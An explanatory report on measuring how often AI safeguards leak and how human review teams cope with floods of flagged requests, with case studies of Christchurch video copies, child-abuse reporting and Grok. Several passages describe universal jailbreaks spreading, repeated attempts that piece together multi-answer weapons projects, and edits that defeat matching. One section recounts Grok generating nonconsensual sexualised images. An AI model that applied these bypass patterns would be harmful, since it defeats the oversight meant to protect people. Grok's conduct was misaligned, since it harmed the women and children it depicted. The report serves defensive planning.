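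Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that doesn't require generating thousands of replies. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They assumed throughout that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody adapts to the model, but people might well share whatever works during a real surge.

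Measuring the tiny probabilities is expensive in itself. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original was to produce it:

estimated risk = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

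This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, a poorly chosen copy can ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy rarely produces the kinds of failure the original is prone to, the few that do turn up get enormous weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original, regularly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful.

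Both approaches need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities. So far the researchers have applied it to replies that run far too long or repeat themselves, not to misuse. The resulting probabilities are also for an artificial set of prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often real users will see a failure.

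OpenAI instead replays past conversations with a new model and counts the bad replies, as described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In the underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also report one prediction that was off by a factor of 21, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, but simulation did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

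OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. At the invented service, 20 leaks in 10 million requests is one in 500,000, so replaying normal traffic would not reliably estimate the leak rate. The surge would raise the rate to about one in 25,000, which is common enough to measure, but the developer would be replaying traffic from before the extra harmful requests arrived.

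### When every request leaks together

Most of these calculations stop holding once someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, because the next thousand requests that use it will mostly succeed or fail together.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a method only if its success rate is above 75% in at least one domain. Its testers found many such methods for some current models and none for others.

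Suppose a method with a 75% success rate spreads online and causes the twentyfold surge. If everyone uses it, 15,000 of the 20,000 harmful requests get an answer, instead of 400. If leaks were independent, chance would rarely move the total outside the range 360 to 440, so a developer who planned for 400 plus a generous margin would still greatly underestimate the total. A surge and a high leak rate are also likely to occur together, because a working method would attract more people.

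Shared failures can also make tests that find no leaks misleading. Suppose a stack stops every harmful request on 98 days out of 100 and none on the other two. Its long-run leak rate is 2%, which averages 20 leaks a day at normal volume. But a developer who ran 1,000 tests on a good day would find no leaks and, using the rule of three, would put the leak rate below 0.3%. All 1,000 results depend on whether a working method is circulating that day, so they count as only one test for estimating the long-run leak rate.

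The formula for repeated attempts is still useful for modelling the search for a universal jailbreak, rather than individual leaks. If each serious attempt has a small chance *d* of finding one, the chance that somebody has succeeded after *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*, where *N* counts attempts by everyone who is looking. At 20,000 harmful requests a day, the surge would take ten days to match the 198,000 queries in which Anthropic's red-teamers found one serious vulnerability. However, most people who make harmful requests aren't searching for a general method, let alone as skilfully as a paid red-teamer.

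Once someone discovers a way past the safeguards, the damage depends mainly on how long the method keeps working. At 15,000 leaks a day, 45,000 occur if the fix takes three days. Cutting the ordinary leak rate from 2% to 1% would have made almost no difference to that total.

### One answer or many

Leaks also differ in how much harm each one does. A single answer can be enough to cause harm if it contains working malware or a private person's home address. In such cases, each of the 400 leaks can do damage by itself, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one request succeeds.

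Other harms need many answers, as Sharma and colleagues assume of weapons projects. If a project needs answers to ten different questions, and every attempt at each has an independent 2% chance, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Attempts at each question | Chance of one particular answer | Chance of all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Practically zero |
| 50 | 64% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 98% | 84% |

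For a project that needs ten answers, a 2% leak rate is good protection against someone who makes 500 requests in total, but poor protection against someone who makes 2,000. That gap is small, because software can send 2,000 requests very quickly unless a rate limit or a ban stops it. If instead 2% of questions always leak and the rest never do, repeating a question doesn't help, and the project stays out of reach. A universal jailbreak removes this difficulty, because the person only has to find it once and can then use it on every question.

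For harms that require many answers, a developer needs to know how much effort the whole project takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a "time-cost" curve, which relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to their chance of succeeding. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it also estimates how long such people would be willing to keep trying. If most would give up after a week, safeguards that take a month to get past would stop nearly all of them, even if the leak rate per request looked high.

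## How many flagged requests can people review?

At the invented service, the safeguards stop 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests that arrive on a normal day. Suppose every stopped request also goes to a human reviewer, who decides what to do about the account. If the safeguards also wrongly flag 0.05% of the 10 million harmless requests, reviewers receive about 5,000 false flags along with the 980 correct ones, so only 16% of flags are correct. The 0.05% rate is an assumption, but it is plausible because Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of all queries in their shadow deployment.

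The service has 60 reviewers, and each can properly examine 120 items a day. Together they can handle 7,200, so they review all 5,980 flags using 83% of their capacity.

In the twentyfold surge, the safeguards stop 19,600 of the 20,000 harmful requests, and total flags rise to 24,600 a day. Reviewers can then cover only 29% of flags, so the backlog grows by 17,400 a day.

When review is slow, the accounts that sent these blocked requests stay open, and their owners can keep trying until a reviewer reaches the case. Harmless users whose requests the system blocked by mistake also wait longer for someone to notice the mistake. The delay doesn't release any answers, because the safeguards have already blocked the requests.

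### Why most flags are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in software that raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking into a computer network. Most of the alarms can be false because break-ins have a low base rate, like the misuse in the earlier classifier example. In the paper's more extreme medical example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive result.

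The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards flag and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the invented service, *b* is 0.0001, *r* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.0005, which gives 16%. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.01% would raise it to almost 50%.

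Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small office network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and one security officer with other duties. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

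He also thought that purity matters even when the officer has time to check every alarm, because people stop taking a system seriously if it is usually wrong. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. They suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. At the invented service, 84% of the alarms are false on a normal day.

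During the surge, there are 19,600 correct flags and the same 5,000 false ones, so about 80% of flags are correct. Each flag is now much more likely to deserve a reviewer's time, but there are far too many to review.

A better classifier therefore helps much more on a normal day than during a surge. Halving the false positive rate would cut the reviewers' normal load from 83% to 48% of capacity. During the surge, it would cut flags only from 24,600 to 22,100, and even a classifier with no false positives would flag 2.7 times as many requests as the team can review.

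### Why waits grow before the team is full

Even at a load of 83%, a queue forms whenever several cases arrive close together, because reviewers can't use the spare time from a quiet hour in a busy one. The less spare time the team has, the longer each queue takes to clear.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to office work of this kind:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per item

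Here ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity, and *c* measures how much the time per item varies (its standard deviation divided by its average). In the simplest version, *c* is 1 and the middle factor equals 1.

The formula describes a single server, so it suits a team in which each reviewer has a separate queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) says online platforms commonly work this way because random assignment spreads distressing work fairly. If the invented service does the same, and its reviewers work eight-hour shifts, each item takes four minutes and the average waits are as follows.

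| Load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 83% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 99% | 6 hours 36 minutes |

Going from 83% to 95% takes only 14% more flags, but the wait nearly quadruples.

These figures hold only if flags arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and the queue has had time to settle. Real flags are more likely to come in bursts, for example when a new trick spreads, and bursts make waits longer. Waits also grow when review times vary more. If most cases take a minute and a few take an hour, *c* is well above 1. A single shared queue that sends each case to the next free reviewer would make waits far shorter at the same load, but it would not let the team review more items in total.

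At a load of 100% or more, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing and never reaches a steady state. If the surge lasts three days, the backlog reaches 52,200 items. The team clears 7,200 items a day, so a new flag at the end of the queue waits about seven days. Once traffic returns to normal, the team can review only 1,220 extra items a day and needs about 43 days to catch up. With 90 reviewers instead of 60, the backlog would reach 41,400 items and the team would clear it in nine days.

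### Can hiring keep up?

To match the surge, the service would need 205 reviewers, and it can't recruit and train 145 people in three days. Hiring looks more promising against slow growth, but Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that it only delays the problem. His starting point is a constraint on any institution that relies on human review:

V × L ≤ C

*V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs to examine one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. During the surge, 24,600 flags at four minutes each need 98,400 minutes of review a day, but the team has 28,800. It can examine 29% of the flags properly, spend an average of 70 seconds on each flag, or do something in between. Naito expects reviewers to miss more errors in every case.

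He then supposes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring adds a fixed number of people. The load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the head start. If *s* is initial capacity divided by initial load, *g* is the annual growth of the load and *a* is the capacity added each year as a share of the original, the time *t* until this happens satisfies:

t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)] / ln(1 + g)

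The head start and the hiring both appear inside logarithms, so large increases in either delay the overload only slightly. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years if there is no other hiring. The invented service, at 83% load, would run out of capacity in about eight and a half months. With 120 reviewers it would last a little over three years, and with 240 it would last another 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the overload by only 11.4 years.

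Slowing the growth in load works better. If the load grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the time to overload would almost double, and if it stopped growing, overload would never occur. Hiring can also keep up indefinitely if the workforce grows by the same percentage as the load.

The algebra is sound, but it is less clear how well it describes misuse monitoring. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and academic peer review, and he calls the constraint itself an "uncalibrated hypothesis". A patent office has to examine every application, but an AI company can block a flagged request without having anyone review it. The number of flags also doesn't have to grow with traffic. Anthropic expected its classifiers to trigger 85% less often for Claude Opus 5, and a few improvements of that size could offset years of growth in use. But such improvements mainly remove false flags, and once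 those are gone, the number of harmful requests limits how much further flags can fall.

### Reviewing the most serious cases first

A team that can't review every flagged request in time can start with those where delay would do the most harm. But reviewers learn how serious a request is only by opening it, so they have to set the order using a classifier's rough estimates.

Lee and colleagues worked out a rule for ordering reviews that allows for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose each hour of delay adds 10 penalty points for a severe case, 5 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. One pile contains cases labelled severe, but only 30% are, and the rest are minor. A second pile contains cases labelled moderate, and all of them are. Delay adds an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 points an hour for each case in the first pile and 5 for each case in the second, so the team should start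 with the second, even though the labels alone would put the first pile ahead. The full rule also gives priority to cases that reviewers can clear quickly, and it gives more weight to a case as it gets older.

They proved that this rule is close to the best possible when a queue runs near its capacity. They then tested it in a simulated moderation system built from real online comments. With ten types of case, it beat the best of 672 versions of a reinforcement-learning system trained to do the same job. They recommend choosing a classifier by how much harm the resulting delays cause, since two classifiers with the same accuracy can produce very different queues. Mistaking a severe case for a minor one does more damage than confusing two minor types, but each counts as one error in an accuracy score.

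Ranking doesn't add review capacity, so how much it helps during a surge depends on what the team ranks by. Even if the invented service could put every correct flag ahead of every false one, reviewers would reach only 37% of the correct flags during the surge, up from 29%. But if only 500 of the 19,600 correct flags concerned weapons and the rest were minor, ranking by severity would let the team examine all 500 on the first day. However, a severe case with a low score may wait far longer than it would have in an unranked queue, and in a long surge nobody may ever open it.

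### Letting AI do part of the review

An AI model can read a flagged conversation, propose a verdict, and leave a person to check it. Microsoft already sends some flagged material to an automated reviewer before any person sees it. Such tools seem like an obvious way to handle a queue of this size because operators can add software capacity in an afternoon.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the AI's draft takes almost no human time, but a person has to check it, and some errors get past the check and come back later as extra work. The human time for an assisted case is therefore the checking time plus the expected time spent on corrections. Assistance can stabilise an overloaded queue only if that total is lower than the time for a case without AI and a large enough share of cases goes through the AI.

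Both conditions are hard to meet at the invented service. If checking a draft takes 45 seconds, and one case in 20 comes back and takes five more minutes, assisted cases average 60 seconds each, a quarter of the usual four minutes. To keep up with the surge, the team has to average no more than 70 seconds over all its cases, so about 94% of flags would have to go through the AI. If checking took 60 seconds, assisted cases would average 75 seconds, and the team would fall behind even with every case assisted.

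The cases that come back also make review times more variable, which can lengthen the queue even when the average time falls. This is mainly a risk for teams with plenty of spare capacity, which gain less from a lower average. A team close to overload can tolerate more variability because its queue grows steeply with load, so even a modest time saving shortens the queue substantially.

In the model, when the queue is long, each minute spent checking one draft delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one they check. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically and did not observe it in a workplace, but it suggests that human checking could be least thorough when request volume is highest, even if nobody is careless.

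Misuse review also differs from the work they had in mind because only some errors come back to reviewers. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, so a wrongful ban can create more review work. But when a reviewer wrongly clears a harmful request, the person who sent it has no reason to complain. A manager who judges AI assistance by the number of cases that come back would therefore see wrongful bans but miss most of the harmful requests that reviewers cleared.

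A developer could go further and let the AI decide most cases alone. Capacity could then grow as fast as traffic, in which case Naito's proposition would no longer apply. Naito objects that if a person is accountable for the outcome, somebody has to check the AI's verdicts, which brings the human workload back. But people can check a random sample instead of every verdict. By the rule of three, if reviewers recheck 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the AI decided 5,000 cases or 500,000. Three reviewers could do this in less than a day. The check covers only the average error rate, though, and the sample could easily miss a rare type of harmful request that the AI always dismisses.

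### Reviewing accounts instead of requests

The calculations so far treat each flag as a separate case, but a reviewer could assess all of an account's flags together. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation makes this practical. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used it to monitor the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer.

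A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can then write a report on all of a user's activity. In the report, the model assigns the activity to a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews it, and cites representative interactions. If the report seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions, along with a random selection of others to check whether the model chose misleading examples.

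Staff compared a varied set of the short summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. The reports on whole accounts are harder to grade because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no percentage. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour it found was some advertising spam, so its success in this period is weak evidence of how it would handle a large volume of serious misuse.

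How much time this saves depends on who is sending the flood of requests. Suppose reviewing an account takes the same four minutes as reviewing a request, and each of the 5,000 false flags belongs to a different user.

| Source of the surge's 19,600 correct flags | Accounts to review each day | Load on the 60 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 persistent users | 5,200 | 72% |
| One actor with 10,000 accounts | 15,000 | 208% |
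| 19,600 unconnected people | 24,600 | 342% |

If 200 people cause the whole surge, the team can review every account and have more time left over than on a normal day. If each request comes from a different person, grouping by account saves no work. The actor with 10,000 accounts falls in between, but the team could review them as a single case if the service could link them.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

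A team can also limit its cases to the number it can examine properly. The simplest way is to raise the score at which a classifier sends a case to a person. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook chose such thresholds. The best use of its reviewers depended on the thresholds for every market and queue together, so its engineers simulated different combinations.

Naito proposes an explicit cap on the hours reviewers spend and limits on how much each person can submit. The cap guarantees that reviewers never have to rush, but the queue will grow without limit if cases keep arriving faster than the team completes them. The institution therefore also has to restrict what enters the queue, and as demand grows, it can admit a smaller and smaller share of cases.

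Some institutions have begun to do this. According to Naito, the research archive arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. Patent offices have long charged extra for long applications, and applicants have adapted. After the European Patent Office raised the price of additional claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charged for claims but not length, applications grew longer. Limiting the number of messages could similarly lead users to put more into each one, which would reduce *V* but increase *L*.

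To estimate the benefit, Naito simulated an institution that limited submissions and imposed longer waits on unusually burdensome ones. In the median run, the institution became overloaded in year 8, compared with year 5 when it only strengthened its review team. Naito chose the ranges for growth rates and other inputs himself, so the three-year delay is an illustration of his assumptions rather than a prediction. Even with both measures, half of the demand exceeded capacity by year 10.

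An AI developer that caps its review queue has to decide what to do with the flags above the cap. During the surge, the invented service would have 17,400 of these flags a day. If it automatically suspended the accounts behind them, about one suspension in five would be a mistake, or some 3,500 a day. On a normal day, the same policy would be wrong 84% of the time. Automatic suspensions are therefore easier to defend during a surge, especially if they are temporary and users can appeal. The developer would not know the share of mistaken flags in advance, but it could estimate it within hours by having reviewers check a few hundred flags chosen at random.

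Random samples also help improve the classifiers over time, because reviewers' decisions are used to train them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) notes that people review only the posts an algorithm selects. If the algorithm wrongly classifies some kind of post as harmless, reviewers never see the examples that would correct it. The paper presents a method for choosing what to send to reviewers that weighs this loss of information against the harm from unreviewed posts and the delays from a longer queue. The loss of information is a reason for a team under pressure to reserve a small part of its time for cases other than the highest-scoring ones.

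### What developers publish about their reviewers

It is hard to tell how close any real review team is to its limit. OpenAI's post on community safety says that a "limited subset of cases" gets a deeper investigation, and in *Transparency & content moderation* the company promises to review outside reports "as quickly as possible". Neither document gives the number of reviewers, their daily caseload or how long a flag waits. Anthropic's overview of its safeguards and its post on hierarchical summarisation don't give these figures either. In a 2025 passage that Al-Sibai quotes in the magazine Futurism, OpenAI referred to "a small team" that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others.

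OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation that the company sent to the US clearing house for such reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. At four minutes each, reviewing them would occupy six people full-time. The figure counts only the cases OpenAI reported, not all the flags its staff had to examine to find them.

A larger staffing figure in the press covers people who rate the quality of ChatGPT's replies and don't decide whether to ban anyone. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that they read users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* puts their number at hundreds of contractors.

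European law requires more disclosure. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI must report periodically on its content moderation, including its use of automated tools and human staff. But the Act covers moderation in general, so a company could describe its staff without revealing how long a flag about malware or weapons waits for review. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest category because of its search function. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include fuller transparency reports and independent audits of how it assesses and reduces risks.

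## What happens to human review in a real flood?

AI developers publish little about their reviewers, so most of the evidence on how review copes with a surge comes from social media companies and the police. Three floods are well documented: copies of a terrorist's video in 2019, reports of child abuse material in the United States, and sexualised images people made with xAI's chatbot Grok around January 2026. They overwhelmed safeguards for different reasons, and a shortage of reviewers was probably not one of the reasons in the Grok case.

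### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives the company's account of what its safeguards did.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifiers for live video | Did not flag the stream |
| User reports | None during the 17-minute stream; the first came 12 minutes after it ended |
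| Fast queue for urgent reports | Did not take the first report, because for videos that had just ended it accepted only reports of suicide |
| Matching against known copies at upload | Blocked more than 1.2 million copies in 24 hours |
| Removal after posting | Took down about 300,000 more |

Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time, but nothing directed any of them to the stream while it was live. The company removed the original within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views. Facebook missed the live stream because its classifiers had seen too few videos of this kind to recognise one, not because of high volume. Rosen says Facebook couldn't simply make the classifiers more sensitive, because streams of violent video games look similar, and if the system flagged thousands of them, reviewers could miss a real emergency.

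The flood came afterwards, when people began uploading copies. Facebook made a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the original so that its software could find and remove similar videos. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million videos in the first 24 hours. The software blocked 1.2 million of these at upload, before anyone saw them. The other 300,000, or 20% of the copies Facebook found, got past this layer. The true percentage was higher if Facebook missed some copies.

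Copies got through because people filmed their screens, cut the video differently or edited it deliberately to defeat the matching. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. A new version could presumably get through repeatedly until Facebook added it to the list. The company added experimental audio matching, which could recognise the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much. It also shared the versions it had found with other platforms, and said it would reconsider which reports go into the fast queue. It rejected a broadcast delay for live video, partly because a delay would also hold up user reports and calls to the emergency services.

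After the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, people flooded YouTube with copies of a video of the attack. At some points in the first few hours, about one copy was uploaded every second, according to Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, in an interview transcribed in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019). Normally, YouTube's software flags a video and a person decides what to do with it, according to Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019). A few hours into the flood, YouTube let the software remove everything it flagged without human review. It also switched off several search functions, and officials felt they were getting the problem under control only after about 24 hours, according to Gulf News' *Inside YouTube struggle to shut down video*, a reprint of a Washington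 Post report. YouTube removed tens of thousands of videos.

If each review takes four minutes, one upload a second would keep 240 reviewers busy at once. YouTube's moderators had other work, but there were thousands of them, so the number of people may have mattered less than the delay. Viewers can copy a flagged video if it stays up while it waits for review.

Skipping review was also less risky here than usual. The software was looking for one known video while a great many people were uploading it, so most of its flags were probably correct. Facebook made the task easier by banning every version, even a short segment in a news report, so nobody had to judge context. YouTube allowed news coverage and knew that its software would remove some of it by mistake, but Mohan said news organisations could appeal and get their videos back. YouTube did not make the change permanent across the site.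 It now says that in most cases its systems send flagged content to a trained reviewer before taking any action.

### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Many reports about people in the United States go to a network of 61 regional task forces. Pizzuro (2025), who heads an advocacy group founded by child-protection professionals, told the Senate that the network represents more than 5,400 agencies.

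The flood of reports to NCMEC has lasted for years, unlike the Christchurch flood. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that platforms sent were unique. Software handles much of this repetition by recognising copies of files that an analyst has already labelled. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. About 1.9 million reports pointed to a particular US state.

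The police can't investigate that many reports. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, platform employees and NCMEC staff. They found that a single task-force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, about eight every working day. The detective has to read each one, decide whether it describes a crime and work out who has jurisdiction, which can take several subpoenas. A detective in Portland, Oregon, estimated that his team investigates about 20% of its tips, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026). In England and Wales, officers handle up to 54 cases at once, with digital forensics running two years behind, according to an inspectorate's finding cited by DigiconAsia.

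Hiring more detectives has limited benefit without more support for investigations. An officer interviewed for *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) said that even ten of him wouldn't be enough without people to carry out search warrants, interview suspects and examine devices. That work takes about six months for one case, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. Platforms had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and a former officer described reaching lower-priority reports after the platform had already deleted the account information. The paper notes that Congress then extended the period to a year by law. The extension reduces the harm done by a backlog but does not shorten the backlog.

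Every task force puts the most serious cases first, but Grossman and colleagues found that reports often contain too little information to rank. Two reports can each describe one person uploading one image, but investigating one may lead nowhere while investigating the other uncovers ongoing abuse. In one case, a report about a single image led to five arrests, including the arrest of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. One officer said many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, but nobody knows what the share would be if the police investigated every report fully.

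Platforms could provide some of the missing information. In 2025, more than 10% of their reports lacked enough detail for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. Twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports, including Amazon AI Services and xAI, left this out of more than half of theirs. Other platforms fail to tick the box that marks an image as a well-known meme. Sharing such a meme is illegal, but the police rarely want to pursue it. In Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah's illustration of a detective's morning, three of these reports take 15 minutes to close.

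Platforms have little reason to report less, because the law requires them to report and the police have to deal with the false alarms. One platform employee told Grossman and colleagues that over-reporting seemed best, then asked them whether that was right. In 2026, New Mexico officials testified that many of Meta's reports were "trash", and a Meta executive blamed federal law for the over-reporting (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Kevin Roughton, who commands the North Carolina task force, said that automated systems report, for example, teenagers swearing at each other in a video game as sexual solicitation of a minor. His comments come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*. Reports in his state rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2026.

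Automation at the platforms also creates work for the police. When software recognises a known image and reports the file without anyone opening it, the platform saves a reviewer's time and spares that person a disturbing image. However, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that the police need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform has viewed. A detective may therefore have to apply for a warrant to see a file that a reviewer could have checked in seconds, and sometimes the file is just a meme. NCMEC can't open such files and sort them first, for the same legal reason.

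### How much of the increase comes from AI?

Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a total of more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) had earlier put the 2025 total at more than 1.5 million, more than twenty times the 2024 figure. But 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon AI Services, which was checking data for training AI models, and they contained nothing the police could act on.

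Even the smaller total is a poor measure of how many people are making abuse images with AI. About half of the 400,000 reports lack enough information to show how AI was involved. More than 145,000 concern people who used AI tools on existing abuse files without a text prompt, more than 30,000 concern attempts to generate new material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed such material. The research institute Childlight warned that changes in detection and reporting may account for part of the rise, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%*. TechStory notes that OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later. A company's figures can grow that fast when it gains users or starts searching more thoroughly.

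Some of the growth is real, though. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group, assess each image. They confirmed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

AI-generated images also take longer to review. Investigators in Minnesota described several people crowding around a monitor to decide whether the child in an image exists. This can take hours, and if they can't tell, local police may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist. The head of the state's team said its resources hadn't changed in ten years. The companies could help by labeling AI-generated files, but they labeled only about 11,000 between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

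Better reports are probably the cheapest remedy. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in early 2026, and that more of them now lead to referrals the police can use. The share of all reports that NCMEC classed as "informational", meaning they had too little detail or were too familiar to act on, fell from about 50% in 2023 to 22% in 2024. But Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* says that better reporting explains only part of that fall.

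### Grok: an overloaded layer or a missing one?

Around the start of 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs. Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection tools, estimated in December that Grok was producing "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute", according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. In January, California's attorney general opened an investigation and the European Union said it was monitoring the company's response. Three minors from Tennessee later sued Grok's developer, xAI, alleging that someone had used Grok to make sexual images of them.

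One image a minute is 1,440 a day. Twelve people could review them all at the pace of the invented service's reviewers, who each check 120 items a day. The peak may have been well above the December estimate, and reviewers would also have had to check false flags. Even so, the estimate doesn't suggest more images than a company of xAI's size could review, provided that something flagged the requests.

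Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that these requests for sexual edits to photos of real people would have been easy to flag. Willner, who has worked on content moderation for nearly two decades, found them distinctive and barely disguised, and he built a classifier for them in about an hour using real examples from X. It covers blunt commands, euphemisms and requests in several languages, but only when someone asks to alter a photo of a real person, so it shouldn't block sexual content in general. Its model follows a written policy, so an operator can correct mistakes by editing the text instead of retraining the model. Each request takes less than 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, so a single card could check 432,000 a day even if it handled them one at a time.

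Willner concludes that platforms which fail to stop this kind of abuse have decided not to. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his company, Zentropi, develops such classifiers. He also hadn't tested this classifier on a second set of examples, and he gives neither a leak rate nor a false positive rate. People didn't disguise their requests partly because nothing was stopping them, and they would start rewording them once a classifier blocked them. The leak rate would then rise, as it did for Facebook when people edited the Christchurch video.

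The evidence still fits a missing layer much better than one overloaded by volume. Even a classifier that missed 30% of the requests would have stopped the other 70%, and it would have slowed down many casual users who didn't want to look for a way around it.

In January, xAI announced measures to stop people from using Grok to create images of others in minimal clothing. At the end of that month, Willner wrote that xAI was blocking these requests only where the law required it, which suggests that the company could recognise them and chose where to block them. xAI eventually stopped Grok from undressing real people, according to Clubic's *Les signalements de contenus pédocriminels liés à l’IA ont bondi*.

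### Do overloaded reviewers make worse decisions?

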